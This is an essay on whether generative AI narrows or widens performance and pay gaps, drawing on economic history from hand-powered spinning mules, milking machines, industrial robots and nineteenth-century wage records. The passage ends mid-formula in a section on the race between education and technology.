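# Machines, Physical Strength and Cognitive Ability: Whether AI Narrows or Widens Skill Gaps

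## What it means for a machine to equalise strength or ability

Powered machines now do most of the heavy work that human muscle once did. An excavator digs a trench at much the same rate whether its operator is strong or weak, so strength now has far less effect on what a worker can produce. Since about 2023, economists and commentators have argued about whether generative AI (software that produces text, computer code or images on request) will do the same for cognitive ability. Some expect it to bring weaker thinkers close to the level of stronger ones. Others expect it to widen the gap, pointing to the computer, whose spread from about 1980 coincided with a growing pay advantage for graduates.

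Both sides of the debate use the phrase "skill gap", which can mean three things. An ability gap is the difference between what two people can do without a machine. A performance gap is the difference between what they produce on a task, with or without a machine. A pay gap is the difference between what they earn. A machine can close one of these gaps while another stays the same or grows.

### Shovels and steam shovels

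The economics writer Noah Smith made the case for narrowing in a 2023 essay on his blog, Noahpinion. He thinks one kind of technology favoured the clever and well-educated fifth of society, and that people came to assume all technology did as the earnings advantage of American graduates rose from the early 1980s to the 2000s. Writing a program, or even using much ordinary software, required people to reason in exact steps and keep track of every detail, which some do much better than others. Computing of that sort was like a shovel, in that the user still supplied the effort and a strong digger got more out of the tool than a weak one.

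In Smith's account, generative AI is closer to a steam shovel because it does the detailed thinking itself and people can direct it in everyday language. Once many more people can produce a competent report or working code, the ability to do so unaided becomes less scarce, and employers have less reason to pay extra for it. Smith cited five early experiments in which AI helped the weakest performers most. He cautioned that AI could level the rewards for skill without reducing inequality overall, because the systems run on large amounts of costly hardware and its owners might collect the gains.

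In economic terms, a shovel is a complement to physical strength and a steam shovel is a substitute for it. The economist Glenn Loury (2026) applies these terms to intelligence. If AI is a complement, it makes capable people more productive, and they pull further ahead. If it is a substitute, it does work that used to require intelligence, so being especially clever is less of an advantage. Loury compares the second case to eyeglasses, which let people with poor sight read, drive and do fine craft work without giving anyone exceptional sight. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, made the comparison with manual labour in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, noting that how fast a worker could dig a ditch mattered until a machine could dig faster than anybody.

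Several readers of Smith's essay disagreed. One doubted that a contrived, low-stakes exercise could reveal much about competitive markets, where they expected AI to have a "multiplicative rather than additive effect". Another compared AI to the website where programmers look up answers: "It will make you faster but it won't make you more clever."

To see what a multiplier would do, suppose that a weaker worker produces 10 units a day and a stronger worker produces 20. The absolute gap between them is the difference, 10 units, and the relative gap is the ratio, 2 to 1.

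| Effect of the machine | Weaker worker | Stronger worker | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 10 | 20 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Adds 30 units to each | 40 | 50 | 10 | 1.25 |
| Triples the output of each | 30 | 60 | 30 | 2.0 |
| Multiplies the weaker worker's output by 2.5 and the stronger's by 2 | 25 | 40 | 15 | 1.6 |
| Multiplies the weaker worker's output by 2 and the stronger's by 4 | 20 | 80 | 60 | 4.0 |
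| Does the whole job, at 100 units | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1.0 |

Tripling both workers' output leaves the relative gap unchanged but triples the absolute gap. Under piece rates that would be a large change in pay, though a researcher who reported only percentage gains would see no change in inequality. In the fourth row, the weaker worker gains more in percentage terms but still falls further behind in units. For the gap to widen on both measures, AI has to multiply the stronger worker's output by more than the weaker's. Mollick allowed for that outcome under the name "kingmaker", in which a few people turn out to have a gift for working with these systems and improve by orders of magnitude. He also described an "escalator", which lifts everyone and leaves their relative positions much the same.

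In a comment at Noahpinion, a reader made a subtler objection to the inference from the early experiments. When a new way of doing a task depends on a different skill, the people who were worst at the old way will gain the most even if the new way is no more equal. The reader imagines scoring everybody by the last three digits of their Social Security number, then by their result on the SAT, the American college entrance test. People with the lowest numbers will improve the most on average, because they are a random sample of SAT scorers and will average out in the middle, but this doesn't show that SAT scores are equal. Similarly, if a workshop gave its craftsmen a computer-controlled cutting machine, the slowest would probably gain the most in the first week, before anyone had time to become an expert with it.

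People who did badly the first time through bad luck will improve with or without AI, and a control group lets the experimenter subtract that rebound. But a control group alone can't show whether AI has equalised performance. For that, a researcher has to measure the whole spread of output among people who have had time to learn the tool, not just who improved most on the first day. One objection is that skill with the tool may hardly matter if customers are content with good-enough work, since employers won't pay much for quality their customers don't want. That is possible, but it depends on demand, which surely differs between trades.

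### Two workers and a forklift

Suppose one warehouse worker can carry 40 kilograms at a time and another only 20, so the stronger one moves twice as much in a day. Their employer then gives each of them a forklift. The ability gap between them is still 20 kilograms, but the performance gap disappears because their output no longer depends on their strength.

A forklift removes the advantage of strength in lifting, but lifting is only one of the tasks that make up a job. Someone still has to steer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Material Moving Machine Operators*, an official American guide to the occupation, lists steady hands and feet and clear sight among the qualities the work requires. A weak worker with good coordination therefore gains a great deal from the forklift, while a strong worker with poor eyesight may now fall behind. The same machine is a substitute for strength and a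 complement to coordination, so the question of whether AI is a substitute or a complement has no single answer for a whole job.

The effect on pay is less clear. If the two workers are otherwise alike, they should now earn the same. Whether they earn more than before depends on how many other people can do the job, and a new driver may need only a few days to learn to use a forklift. In May 2024 the median forklift operator in the United States earned $46,390 a year and the median hand labourer $37,680. That gap of about 23 per cent is small compared with the difference in the weight they can move. The median crane operator earned $66,370. Crane operators may need several months of training, typically have several years of experience in related work, and in some states and cities must hold a licence. The comparison is rough, because many crane operators work in construction, where machine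 operators generally earn more, but it fits the idea that operators are paid well when few people can run their machine.

David Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, argues that, as a rule, workers gain from automation if they supply the tasks it leaves to people, and lose if they mainly supply the task it takes over. A construction worker who is expert with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator will generally see his wages fall. Even workers who supply the right task may gain little if plenty of others can supply it too. In Autor's extreme example, so many people became estate agents when house prices rose that average earnings in the business did not rise at all.

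Ten years later, *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) extended this argument by treating expertise as both a source of higher pay and a barrier to entry, since people who lack it cannot take the job. Automation can therefore raise pay by removing the easy part of a job, or lower it by removing the expert part. The paper's running example is two American office jobs whose routine tasks computers took over. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Stock and inventory clerks lost the checking of goods against specifications and kept the counting, stocking and weighing. After adjusting for inflation, inventory clerks earned about $14.30 an hour in 1980 and accounting clerks $13.07. By 2018 inventory clerks earned $12.43 and accounting clerks $18.17. The number of inventory clerks had nearly tripled, while the number of accounting clerks had fallen by almost a third.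 Computers did not cause all of these changes, but the reversal in pay would be hard to predict from knowing only that both jobs were open to automation.

This is the main reason not to treat a narrower performance gap as a narrower pay gap. The economist Guy Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, adds that experiments with AI give everyone the same task, whereas people in a real firm do different ones. A junior lawyer drafts memos, for example, while a partner deals with clients. If AI writes good memos, an experiment on memo-writing will show juniors catching up, but a firm with the same AI may hire fewer juniors. Performance could also converge within every occupation while pay diverges between occupations, if AI raises output in well-paid office work and does little for cleaners or cooks. Economists often summarise broader pay differences like these with the skill premium, the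 extra pay that skilled workers earn over less skilled ones, usually measured by comparing graduates with non-graduates.

Loury expects the premium on high-level thinking to rise before any levelling sets in, because he thinks AI leaves people the task of evaluating its output. A junior analyst can have a system produce a polished financial report in seconds, but knowing whether the report's assumptions make sense takes judgement, and an experienced analyst has more of that. His prediction depends on how long AI lacks such judgement.

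### Cognitive ability and its stand-ins

Strength is fairly easy to define. Cognitive ability is harder, but psychologists use the term in a specific sense. People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, arithmetic, memory or spatial reasoning, tend to do well on the others. Charles Spearman observed this in 1904, and *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* (Procopio, Keser and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of the most consistently replicated findings in psychology. Spearman proposed that a common factor, general cognitive ability or *g*, explained the pattern. It typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in intelligence test scores, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (2021). Most psychologists treat *g* as a real attribute that causes people to do well or badly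 on the tests, but others think it is only a summary of the scores.

The forklift is a weaker comparison for AI because scores on different cognitive tests are correlated. How much a person can carry is presumably a poor guide to how well that person steers, so a forklift changes which workers do best. By contrast, someone who writes a good draft unaided is also likelier than average to notice what is wrong with a bad one, so if AI takes over the drafting, the same people may stay ahead at checking. However, the common factor leaves roughly half of the variation unexplained, so plenty of people will be mediocre at drafting and good at checking.

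Studies of AI at work rarely measure ability directly, and instead group people by something easier to observe. In the experiments that Lichtinger reviews, researchers divided customer-support agents by experience, writers and consultants by their scores on an earlier exercise, and members of the public by whether their education had continued after high school. Schooling is a reasonable but rough proxy for cognitive ability. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (2020) describes a pooled analysis of 59 samples, totalling 84,828 people, in which the correlation between intelligence in youth and later education was 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect match. Squaring that figure shows that the two share a little under a third of their variation. The link also appears to be weakening. *Correlation between cognitive ability and educational attainment weakens over birth cohorts*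 (2023) reports a correlation with years of schooling above 0.63 for the oldest people in its data, born from 1950, and under 0.50 for those born after 1980.

Experience is an even less direct measure of ability. A newly hired support agent may be very bright but not know the products yet. If AI helps that agent most, it has supplied knowledge that more experienced colleagues learned on the job. That is useful to know, but it does not directly test Smith's claim about natural ability. A low score on an earlier exercise is a better measure, though it reflects a mix of general ability, practice at that kind of exercise, and luck.

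### When the ability itself changes

The forklift example assumes that the workers' strength stays the same, which is reasonable over a week but perhaps not over a career. The historian Harold James (2023) observes that as machines took over hard physical labour, working people became "weaker, but also healthier". Car workers who once bent and lifted all day now watch monitors, and those who want to stay strong go to the gym. James sees the same pattern in mental work. Shop assistants no longer do complex sums, and many people have stopped thinking at work and do crosswords and sudoku instead.

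He offers this as an observation, without measurements, and the mental half of the claim is much more speculative than the physical half. If he is right, a machine can alter the ability gap as well as hide it. Everyone may lose some unaided skill, or the loss may fall mainly on people who do not practise in their own time. In the second case, the ability gap would widen while the performance gap stayed closed. Whether the loss matters depends partly on how often people have to manage without the machine. A warehouse can wait for a replacement forklift, but a doctor who relies on software to read a scan may have to catch its mistakes.

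Different kinds of evidence bear on different gaps. Economists track pay for strength and skill through two centuries of wage records, and trace single technologies as they spread unevenly across places and workplaces. They also use formal models to work out when a machine should narrow or widen a gap, including the case of a machine that thinks better than anyone. For AI, controlled experiments and workplace records measure the performance gap. Researchers test the ability gap by taking the AI away and seeing what people can still do. Effects on the pay gap appear slowly in data on jobs and wages.

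## Powered machines and the pay for physical strength

Some machines of the Industrial Revolution required more strength than the tools they replaced. One was the spinning mule, which Samuel Crompton made public in 1780. It drew out and twisted many cotton threads at once on a moving carriage, and for its first ten years the spinner supplied all the power. Spinning by hand had been the most important paid work for Englishwomen, and around 1770 perhaps a fifth of women and children did some spinning during the year. By 1788 most of the mule spinners in one well-documented Lancashire business were men.

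### Samuel Oldknow's spinners

Tertzakian (2024), in *The Creation of a Gendered Division of Labor in Mule Spinning*, traced this change through the accounts of Samuel Oldknow, a maker of fine muslin who gave out cotton to spinners near his warehouse at Anderton and paid them by the pound. Tertzakian collected 845 entries from 1788 to 1792, with gaps, recording the weight of the yarn, its fineness and the payment, and inferred each spinner's sex from the first name. Spinners measured fineness by the count, the number of 840-yard lengths in a pound of yarn, so a higher count means a thinner thread.

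In 1788 Oldknow paid men and women the same rate for the same yarn, from about 5 shillings a pound at count 60 to 15 shillings at count 100. Women earned slightly more per batch on average, at 27.4 shillings against 25.5 for men. Men earned more only on the finest yarn. Above count 80, no woman earned more than 50 shillings for a batch, while some men earned as much as 108. By 1790 only men were spinning yarn finer than count 90, which paid best, so men could earn more even though piece rates were equal.

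Tertzakian's explanation is the size of the machines. The earliest mules had 20 to 30 spindles, but by the end of the 1780s some had as many as 130, and driving them by hand took considerable upper-body strength. Fine yarn suited the larger mules because each spindle needed less power. According to an 1824 engineering handbook, one horsepower could drive 500 spindles at count 48 and 1,000 at the finer count 110. Fine thread also took longer to spin, so a spinner needed more spindles to make up the time. Oldknow paid by weight and count regardless of the mule's size, so a spinner strong enough to work a larger one kept the whole gain. Mill owners later claimed a share of it through price lists, adopted by Bolton's spinning trade by 1813 and Manchester's in 1829, which set a lower rate per pound for yarn from longer mules.

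The hand-powered mule was thus a complement to strength, like Noah Smith's shovel.

It is less certain how far strength explains the men's takeover. Oldknow's clerks did not record the number of spindles or the hours worked, so Tertzakian infers the link between fine yarn and large mules from later evidence, such as Crompton's survey of 1811. In Chorley, a fine-spinning district near Anderton, the average mule then had 343 spindles, compared with 255 in Oldham, where spinners made coarser yarn. But by 1811 steam or water helped drive the machines.

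The historian Joyce Burnette argued in a 2008 book, *Gender, Work and Wages in Industrial Revolution Britain*, that women left mule spinning as the machines became too large for them, and put their limit at about 90 spindles. Paul Minoletti disagreed, noting that Oldknow's factory at Stockport had no women mule spinners in 1793, although its smallest mules had only 108 spindles, which he thought women could manage. He blamed ideas about men's and women's work that hardened with the factory system. Tertzakian replies that men already dominated the work at Anderton before the factory opened. That is a good answer on timing, but it doesn't show that strength was the reason. In late 1788 the accounts list 105 men and only 11 women, when those women earned as much per batch as the men. Custom may have kept women off the mule even while they were strong enough to work it, and Tertzakian leaves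 open why men took up the first, small machines.

### The self-acting mule

Steam engines began to drive spinning mules in Manchester in 1795, but the spinner still had to help move the carriage and wind the yarn. The engineer Richard Roberts patented a self-acting mule in 1825 and an improved version in 1830. Its carriage ran out and back under power, so the spinner no longer had to push it. If men held the job because they were strong, mill owners could now have hired women for less. But men continued to operate the mules, even though Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning factories had relied mostly on women and children for decades.

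Historians have argued about the reason since the 1970s. William Lazonick stressed industrial relations, meaning the power of the spinners' unions and how work was organised on the shop floor. Mary Freifeld stressed skill, arguing that the self-acting mule was less automatic than its name suggests and still needed an expert to run it. Tertzakian also notes arguments that employers may have found men more effective as supervisors and that replacing an established system of work would have been expensive.

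These explanations have different consequences for pay. If Freifeld is right, the self-acting mule resembles the forklift, since it took over the pushing but left a task that required an ability only some people had, and the men kept their pay by supplying that ability. If Lazonick is right, a group can keep earning a premium after the ability that first justified it has stopped mattering, provided the group is organised well enough to keep others out. Both could be right, because a union could have limited who got the chance to learn the skill. Evidence from mills with weak unions would help to separate the two explanations, as would records of how long beginners took to learn the machine. The Anderton accounts can't separate them, since they end more than thirty years before Roberts's patent. They do suggest that unions came too late to create the men's dominance, because the earliest known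 union of male spinners in the area, at Stockport, dates from 1792, though unions could still have preserved that dominance.

### A model of brains and brawn

*Strength and Power in the Industrial Revolution* (2009), a comment on Burnette's book, describes how, in the longer run, technology and the movement of work between industries turned "a world of 'brawn' jobs" into one of "brain" jobs. Galor and Weil (1993), in *The Gender Gap, Fertility and Growth*, put this idea into a simple model in which men and women have equal mental ability but men have more physical strength. Their example, like Smith's, is the move from shovels to mechanical diggers, which brings men's and women's output closer together.

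In the model, total output is

Y = a[αK^ρ + (1 − α)M^ρ]^(1/ρ) + bP

where K is machinery and other physical capital, M is mental labour and P is physical labour. The letters a, b and α are fixed numbers, and ρ, which must be below 1, sets how easily machinery and mental labour can replace each other. Physical labour sits outside the brackets, so each unit of it adds b to output however much machinery there is. Mental labour shares the brackets with machinery, and each unit of it adds more as machinery accumulates. Galor and Weil assume that workers earn what their labour adds. If w is the return to mental labour, a woman earns w and a man earns w + b.

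Suppose w and b both start at £10 a day, so the woman earns £10 and the man £20. In one case the formula allows, w rises with the square root of the machinery available to each couple. Nine times as much machinery then triples w to £30, so the woman earns £30 and the man £40. The ratio of his pay to hers falls from 2 to about 1.33. Strength still adds £10 to his pay, but that is now a quarter of the total instead of half.

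Galor and Weil use the model mainly to explain falling birth rates. As women's wages rise, time spent raising children costs a family more in lost earnings, so couples have fewer children. Slower population growth then leaves more machinery per worker, which raises women's wages again. American women's full-time earnings did rise from 46 per cent of men's in 1890 to 67 per cent in 1988, though many things besides machinery changed over that period.

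Their central assumption is that machinery helps mental work proportionally more than physical work. They argue that physical capital had, "at least so far", replaced strength better than it replaced thinking. The model also gives every person the same mental ability, so it can show women catching up with men but not some men pulling ahead of others.

### New machines in Mexican factories

Juhn, Ujhelyi and Villegas-Sanchez (2013), in *Men, Women, and Machines*, looked for this effect inside factories. They started from the premise that computerised machinery needs less physical strength than older machinery. They cite American evidence, including Michelle Rendall (2010) on the declining need for physical strength and Bruce Weinberg (2000), who found that women's employment grew more where workers used computers more. If the premise is right, new machinery should help women in production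 jobs, where strength had mattered, and make little difference to their position in offices.

Juhn and her colleagues used the North American Free Trade Agreement, which took effect in 1994, to test this. The United States cut its tariffs on Mexican goods by different amounts in different industries, and larger cuts gave Mexican firms a stronger reason to start exporting and to modernise. The researchers followed 938 mostly medium and large manufacturers from 1991 to 2000. Firms in industries with larger cuts were more likely to begin exporting, and they invested more in new, automatic machinery from developed countries. In an industry with the average cut of 5.2 percentage points, the ratio of women to men in blue-collar jobs rose by about 20 per cent more than in an industry with no cut, and the ratio of women's total blue-collar wages to men's rose by about 24 per cent more. There was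 no such effect in white-collar work.

The contrast between the two kinds of work is the most persuasive part of the study, because a general decline in prejudice or rise in women's education should have helped women in the office too. A survey of the same firms also supports the strength explanation. Employers who preferred men for blue-collar jobs overwhelmingly gave "heavy work" as the reason, and they had no particular preference for men as managers.

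Juhn and her colleagues recorded workers' sex but did not measure their strength. New foreign owners may also account for some of the change, since the estimated effects on employment and total wages shrank once the study controlled for foreign ownership. The evidence on pay rates is weaker than the evidence on jobs. Women's blue-collar wages rose relative to men's in the main analysis, but this result did not hold after controlling for how many women each firm employed at the start. Firms that had newly begun to export also raised white-collar wages relative to blue-collar ones, so the machinery that helped more women get blue-collar jobs may also have widened the pay gap between blue-collar and white-collar workers.

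### Industrial robots in the United States

Industrial robots take this substitution further because they can do the physical task without an operator. The economist Benjamin Lerch compared American local labour markets whose industries adopted robots at different rates between 1993 and 2014. Manufacturing industries with more physically demanding work adopted more robots. According to the American Economic Association's *The uneven labor market impact of industrial robots* (2025), a summary of Lerch's study, robots reduced employment by 3.7 percentage points among men and 1.6 points among women. Men's wages also fell more, and each additional robot per thousand workers narrowed the gender wage gap by 0.348 per cent.

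Women gained on men here only because men lost more. The robots did not level employment in general, since they cut it by 4.5 points among non-White workers and 1.8 points among White workers. The difference between the sexes also doesn't directly measure what strength is worth, because most of it, Lerch says, arose outside manufacturing. When factory workers lose their jobs, they spend less in local shops and restaurants, which then need fewer staff, so a machine can affect the pay and employment of people whose own work it doesn't change.

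### The Norwegian milkmaids

Milking machines replaced women on Norwegian dairy farms. Women, especially young unmarried ones, had traditionally done the milking by hand while men worked outdoors. Norway lifted import restrictions on farm equipment in 1951, and the number of milking machines rose from 6,357 to 39,924 over the decade. The number of women working as hired farm hands fell by 80 per cent between 1948 and 1961.

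*Gender-Biased Technological Change* (Ager, Goñi and Salvanes, 2023) used national registers to follow these women, comparing municipalities that depended heavily on dairying with others. The published article (2026) tracks about 725,000 Norwegians. The American Economic Association's *Technological change and the transformation of women's work in the twentieth century* (2026) summarises its results for people who turned 16 in 1970. In the first five years, women from areas with more machines fell 4 to 13 places in an income ranking from 1 to 100 for each additional milking machine per farm. They began to recover around the fifteenth year. After 20 to 25 years they ranked above women from areas with fewer machines and had gained about 5 places relative to men.

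The displaced women gained by leaving farming. They moved to towns more often than men did, went on to higher education and found skilled jobs in Norway's growing services and public sector. Many of the men could stay where they were because there was still work in construction, fishing and forestry. Ager and colleagues argue that many of the women had already been better suited to other work, but the expense of moving and the loss of family ties had kept them on the farm. If so, the machine led them to make a move that later benefited them.

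The men may have lost out because rural jobs still paid for their strength, which gave them less reason to retrain. The study's results fit that explanation but don't test it directly. The researchers also compared milking machines with tractors to check whether they were picking up the effects of farm machinery in general, and the effect of the milking machines held up. The average gain was modest. In the 2023 version, an increase of one standard deviation in a woman's exposure to the machines (a typical difference between municipalities) eventually moved her up the income ranking by about one place. The women also had advantages that workers displaced elsewhere might lack. Most were under 26, the economy was growing, and some could attend a nearby college.

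### How the premium moved

All the studies so far compare men with women, because the average difference in strength between the sexes is large and historical records rarely measure individuals' strength. In 2000, the economist Finis Welch used the same comparison to explain why the pay gap between men and women in the United States narrowed during the 1980s even as overall inequality grew. *Gender wage gap trends in Europe* (Kaya, 2023) sets out his argument. Welch treated every worker as a mix of brains (cognitive and interpersonal skills) and brawn (strength and motor skills). If technology raises the price of brains relative to brawn, and women have relatively more brains in their mix, women gain on men, and men with more brains also gain on men with fewer.

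The table gives an invented example with four workers, each paid for the units of brains and brawn they supply.

| Worker | Brains | Brawn | Pay when brains earn £1 a unit and brawn £2 | Pay when brains earn £3 a unit and brawn £1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man A | 10 | 10 | £30 | £40 |
| Man B | 4 | 10 | £24 | £22 |
| Woman C | 10 | 4 | £18 | £34 |
| Woman D | 4 | 4 | £12 | £16 |

The change in prices reduces the ratio of the average man's pay to the average woman's from 1.8 to about 1.24, though nobody's ability changes. But the pay gap between the two men triples from £6 to £18, and so does the gap between the two women. Man B drops from second-best paid to third, and his pay falls.

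Bacolod and Blum (2005), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, estimated how much more jobs in the United States paid for each extra point of cognitive skill, motor skill, strength and skill in dealing with people. They scored each job for these four requirements using the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, an official description of more than 12,000 jobs, with each set of scores having an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. They then matched the scores to the wages that workers reported in a national survey between 1968 and 1990. Their estimates for each skill held the other skills, education, age and sex constant.

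Between 1970 and 1990, the return to cognitive skill rose and the return to motor skill fell. In 1970, moving to a job that required one standard deviation more cognitive skill, roughly the step from carpenter to draughtsman, was associated with 5.2 per cent higher pay. By 1990 the figure was 16 per cent. For one standard deviation more motor skill, it fell from 8 per cent to 5 per cent. The direction of both changes is clearer than their size. The 1970 estimate for cognitive skill is low and imprecise, and measured from the early to mid-1970s the rise is closer to 70 per cent. The scores also measure what jobs require, which is only a proxy for workers' abilities.

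Women were moving into the kind of job whose pay was rising. Among high school graduates, the ratio of cognitive to motor skill in women's jobs rose from 0.98 in 1970 to 1.06 in 1990, while in men's jobs it barely moved. Bacolod and Blum first concluded that changes in the pay for skills explained over 80 per cent of the narrowing of the gender pay gap, which was probably too high. According to Kaya, the version they published in 2010 puts the share at 20 per cent. The larger figure seems to include changes in the pay for other characteristics, such as age, which may account for part of the difference.

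Within each sex and level of education, the same changes in skill prices widened inequality. Bacolod and Blum attribute to them up to 40 per cent of the rise in inequality among college graduates and about 20 per cent among high school graduates. Their breakdown by period suggests some caution, because the 40 per cent figure comes from 1969 to 1975. In the 1980s, changes in measured prices explain almost none of the widening among college graduates, so the cause lay in differences between workers that the job scores do not capture.

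The shift did not happen in every country either. Kaya repeated the exercise for 1994 to 2008 and found that changing skill prices accounted for around 20 per cent of the narrowing of the gender gap in the United States and Austria, and 7 per cent in the United Kingdom. In Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain, they tended to widen the gap. Where the shift did happen, technology may not be the only cause. Kaya cites a model by Rachel Ngai and Barbara Petrongolo in which the growth of services creates jobs that need less physical strength, whatever machines are in use.

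Strength plays almost no part in these price changes. Bacolod and Blum use "motor skill" to mean dexterity and coordination, and the jobs that score highest on it include physician, machinist and jeweller. They estimated the pay for strength separately and found that, between 1968 and 1990, jobs that demanded more of it paid no significant premium after allowing for the other skills. If Tertzakian is right that Oldknow's best-paid spinners earned more because they could push a bigger machine, the premium for strength disappeared at some point between then and 1968, but records from such different times and places can't show when.

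Pay remained unequal after machines made physical strength matter less, because the premium moved from strength to cognitive skill, which people also have in unequal amounts. After adjusting for inflation, a job that needed one standard deviation more cognitive skill paid a college graduate about $64 more a week in the late 1960s and $141 more by 1990. For workers who had not finished high school, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

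## Wage records since 1800 and the pay for skill

In the nineteenth century, factories made many craft skills less valuable, as the forklift does with physical strength. A shoemaker who could cut, stitch and finish a whole shoe lost work to less skilled people who each repeated one step. Economic historians call this deskilling and have traced it through parish registers, censuses and payrolls. The same records also show employers hiring more clerks and managers, and clerks' pay rising relative to labourers'.

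### Artisans and factory hands

In England, deskilling began before the factories. De Pleijt and Weisdorf (2015), in *Human Capital Formation from Occupations*, graded the occupations of more than 30,000 men in 26 parishes between 1550 and 1850 by the skill their work required. Unskilled workers made up about 20 per cent of the men in the late sixteenth century and 39 per cent by the early nineteenth, and their share rose sharply after 1700. The share of weavers, tanners, smiths and other manual workers of low or middling skill shrank. In farming, larger farmers and hired hands replaced small husbandmen, a change that had little to do with machines. In two of the biggest parishes, the share of men in highly skilled trades, including those who built and ran machinery, grew modestly over the same period.

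The early figures are less reliable because ministers recorded an occupation for only 13 per cent of men in the first half-century, compared with 69 per cent in the last. If they at first recorded only men of standing, the workforce would seem to lose skill as they began to include labourers. De Pleijt and Weisdorf found the same decline when they used only the years in which at least 95 per cent of men had a recorded occupation. This resolves most of the concern, though 26 parishes are a tiny part of the country.

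The best-known losers were the cotton handloom weavers. According to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*, they averaged 240 pence a week in 1806, about twice what factory workers earned. By 1820 they earned 99 pence, while factory pay was still near 120. One power loom could produce more cloth than 10 to 20 people weaving at home. Weavers' pay probably also fell because many hand spinners had taken up weaving after machines replaced them.

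The most detailed evidence on deskilling comes from an inquiry that the United States Congress ordered in the 1890s. Officials took hundreds of precisely defined products, such as 100 pairs of men's calf lace shoes, and listed every step in making them by the old hand method and by the latest factory method. In *De-skilling* (2024), Atack, Margo and Rhode sorted the workers on each step into skilled (artisans and white-collar staff) and less skilled (machine operatives and labourers). In about 36 per cent of the steps, less skilled workers did a larger share of the work under the factory method.

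Atack and colleagues then asked how much of the deskilling came from powered machines. A direct comparison could mislead, because owners chose which steps to power and may have had other reasons to hire cheaper workers there. The researchers therefore predicted the use of power from the verbs describing each hand task, since engineers of the time knew how to mechanise some actions and not others. By this estimate, steam and water power explain about 16 per cent of the deskilling, or roughly 6 of the 36 percentage points. Splitting the work into narrower jobs explains much more, and owners had been doing that well before steam engines were common. One weakness is that, for about three-quarters of the products, officials had to reconstruct the hand method from people who had once used it, in one case as far back as 1813.

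Splitting up a job also changes who earns what. An artisan who works alone does the hard and easy steps for a single income, but an employer who divides the work can pay a skilled wage for the hard steps only. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2023) measured this with the same inquiry in *Wage Inequality in American Manufacturing, 1820-1940*. The spread of pay across the steps of a product was about 90 per cent wider under the factory method, and the division of labour accounted for roughly twice as much of the difference as powered machinery did. The comparison makes the old workshops look slightly more equal than they were, because in 27 per cent of them one person did everything. Inequality inside those shops was zero by definition, whatever the pay gap between the artisan and a labourer elsewhere.

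Factories also needed some skilled people. In *Skill Intensity and Rising Wage Dispersion in Nineteenth-Century American Manufacturing*, Atack, Bateman and Margo (2004) found that between 1850 and 1880 average pay was lower in plants with more workers but higher in plants with more capital or steam power. Large plants employed many low-paid operatives, while steam engines required people who could install and maintain them. In *Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor*, Katz and Margo (2014) give the example of a sewing machine factory with 57 workers. Only three were machinists, who made dies and maintained the machinery. They earned $2.50 a day, among the best wages in the plant, while the engineer earned $3.00 and the foreman $3.50.

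Katz and Margo used census records to track this split in manufacturing and then in the whole American economy, including child workers and, before emancipation, enslaved people.

| Share of workers, per cent | Manufacturing, 1850 | Manufacturing, 1910 | Whole economy, 1850 | Whole economy, 1910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-collar | 3.1 | 11.9 | 6.9 | 19.7 |
| Artisans | 39.4 | 22.8 | 11.6 | 11.9 |
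| Operatives, labourers and service workers | 57.5 | 65.4 | 28.7 | 37.9 |
| Farmers and farm supervisors | – | – | 23.9 | 16.6 |
| Farm labourers | – | – | 28.8 | 13.9 |

In manufacturing, the share of middle-skill jobs shrank while the shares of high-skill and low-skill jobs grew, a pattern economists call hollowing out. In the economy as a whole, artisans kept their share of jobs, and the least skilled jobs became less common because many people left farm labouring. Employers in general wanted more skill, although someone who looked only at factories would conclude that machines had made it less valuable.

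Pay followed a similar pattern. Katz and Margo estimated wages from the records of army forts, which hired civilian workers. Artisans earned 1.94 times as much as common labourers in the 1820s and 1.95 times as much in the 1870s. The ratio probably held steady because growing cities needed builders and hired the artisans whom factories no longer wanted. Clerks' pay rose from 1.89 to 2.24 times a labourer's over the same period. These figures are averages for white men of typical skill in each occupation. They do not capture the lost pay of a shoemaker who ended up tending a machine, because he no longer counted as an artisan.

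### Electric motors and high schools

Steam-powered plants needed many unskilled workers to shovel coal and move heavy materials between machines. From the 1890s, electric motors eliminated much of that work. Some industries also adopted continuous-process production, in which material flows through the plant with little handling.

The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz argued that these changes turned machinery from a substitute for skilled workers into a complement to them. In *The Origins of Technology-Skill Complementarity* (1998), they compared American industries between 1909 and 1929. Those with more capital per worker, and those that took more of their power from purchased electricity, paid their production workers substantially more. In 1940 they also employed more educated blue-collar workers. This is a correlation, and some of the causation may run the other way, since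 firms that already had educated workers may have found it easier to electrify. But the evidence covers factory workers as well as office workers, so growing numbers of clerks cannot be the whole explanation.

Gray (2013), in *Taking technology to task*, looked at the tasks that made up each occupation and again found hollowing out, with workers in the middle losing ground to those at both extremes. Electrification raised the demand for clerical, numerical, planning and people skills relative to manual skill. Workers in blue-collar jobs that required dexterity were among those who lost ground.

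Pay gaps in manufacturing narrowed even though employers wanted more educated workers. Using Massachusetts records, Atack, Margo and Rhode tracked the ratio of the median production worker's pay to pay at the 10th percentile. The ratio fell from the 1890s to the late 1930s, most quickly after 1900, as electric motors' share of factory horsepower rose from about 1.5 per cent in 1895 to a third in 1920. Across 42 industries, electrification accounted for about 80 per cent of the fall in the ratio between 1895 and 1920. Atack and colleagues think the main reason is that electricity removed the worst-paid jobs. If so, part of the narrowing came from coal shovellers leaving the payroll, and the wage tables do not record whether they found better jobs.

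The pay gap at the top narrowed because more people had the skills employers wanted. High schools spread quickly across the United States between 1910 and 1940, and Goldin and Katz suggest that the resulting supply of educated workers may have prevented technology from raising inequality.

### The race between education and technology

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen described this contest in the 1970s as a race between education and technology. Technology raises the demand for skilled workers, schools and colleges raise the supply, and the skill premium depends on which is moving faster. Economists usually write it as

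ln(w_S / w_U) = [D − ln(S / U)] / σ

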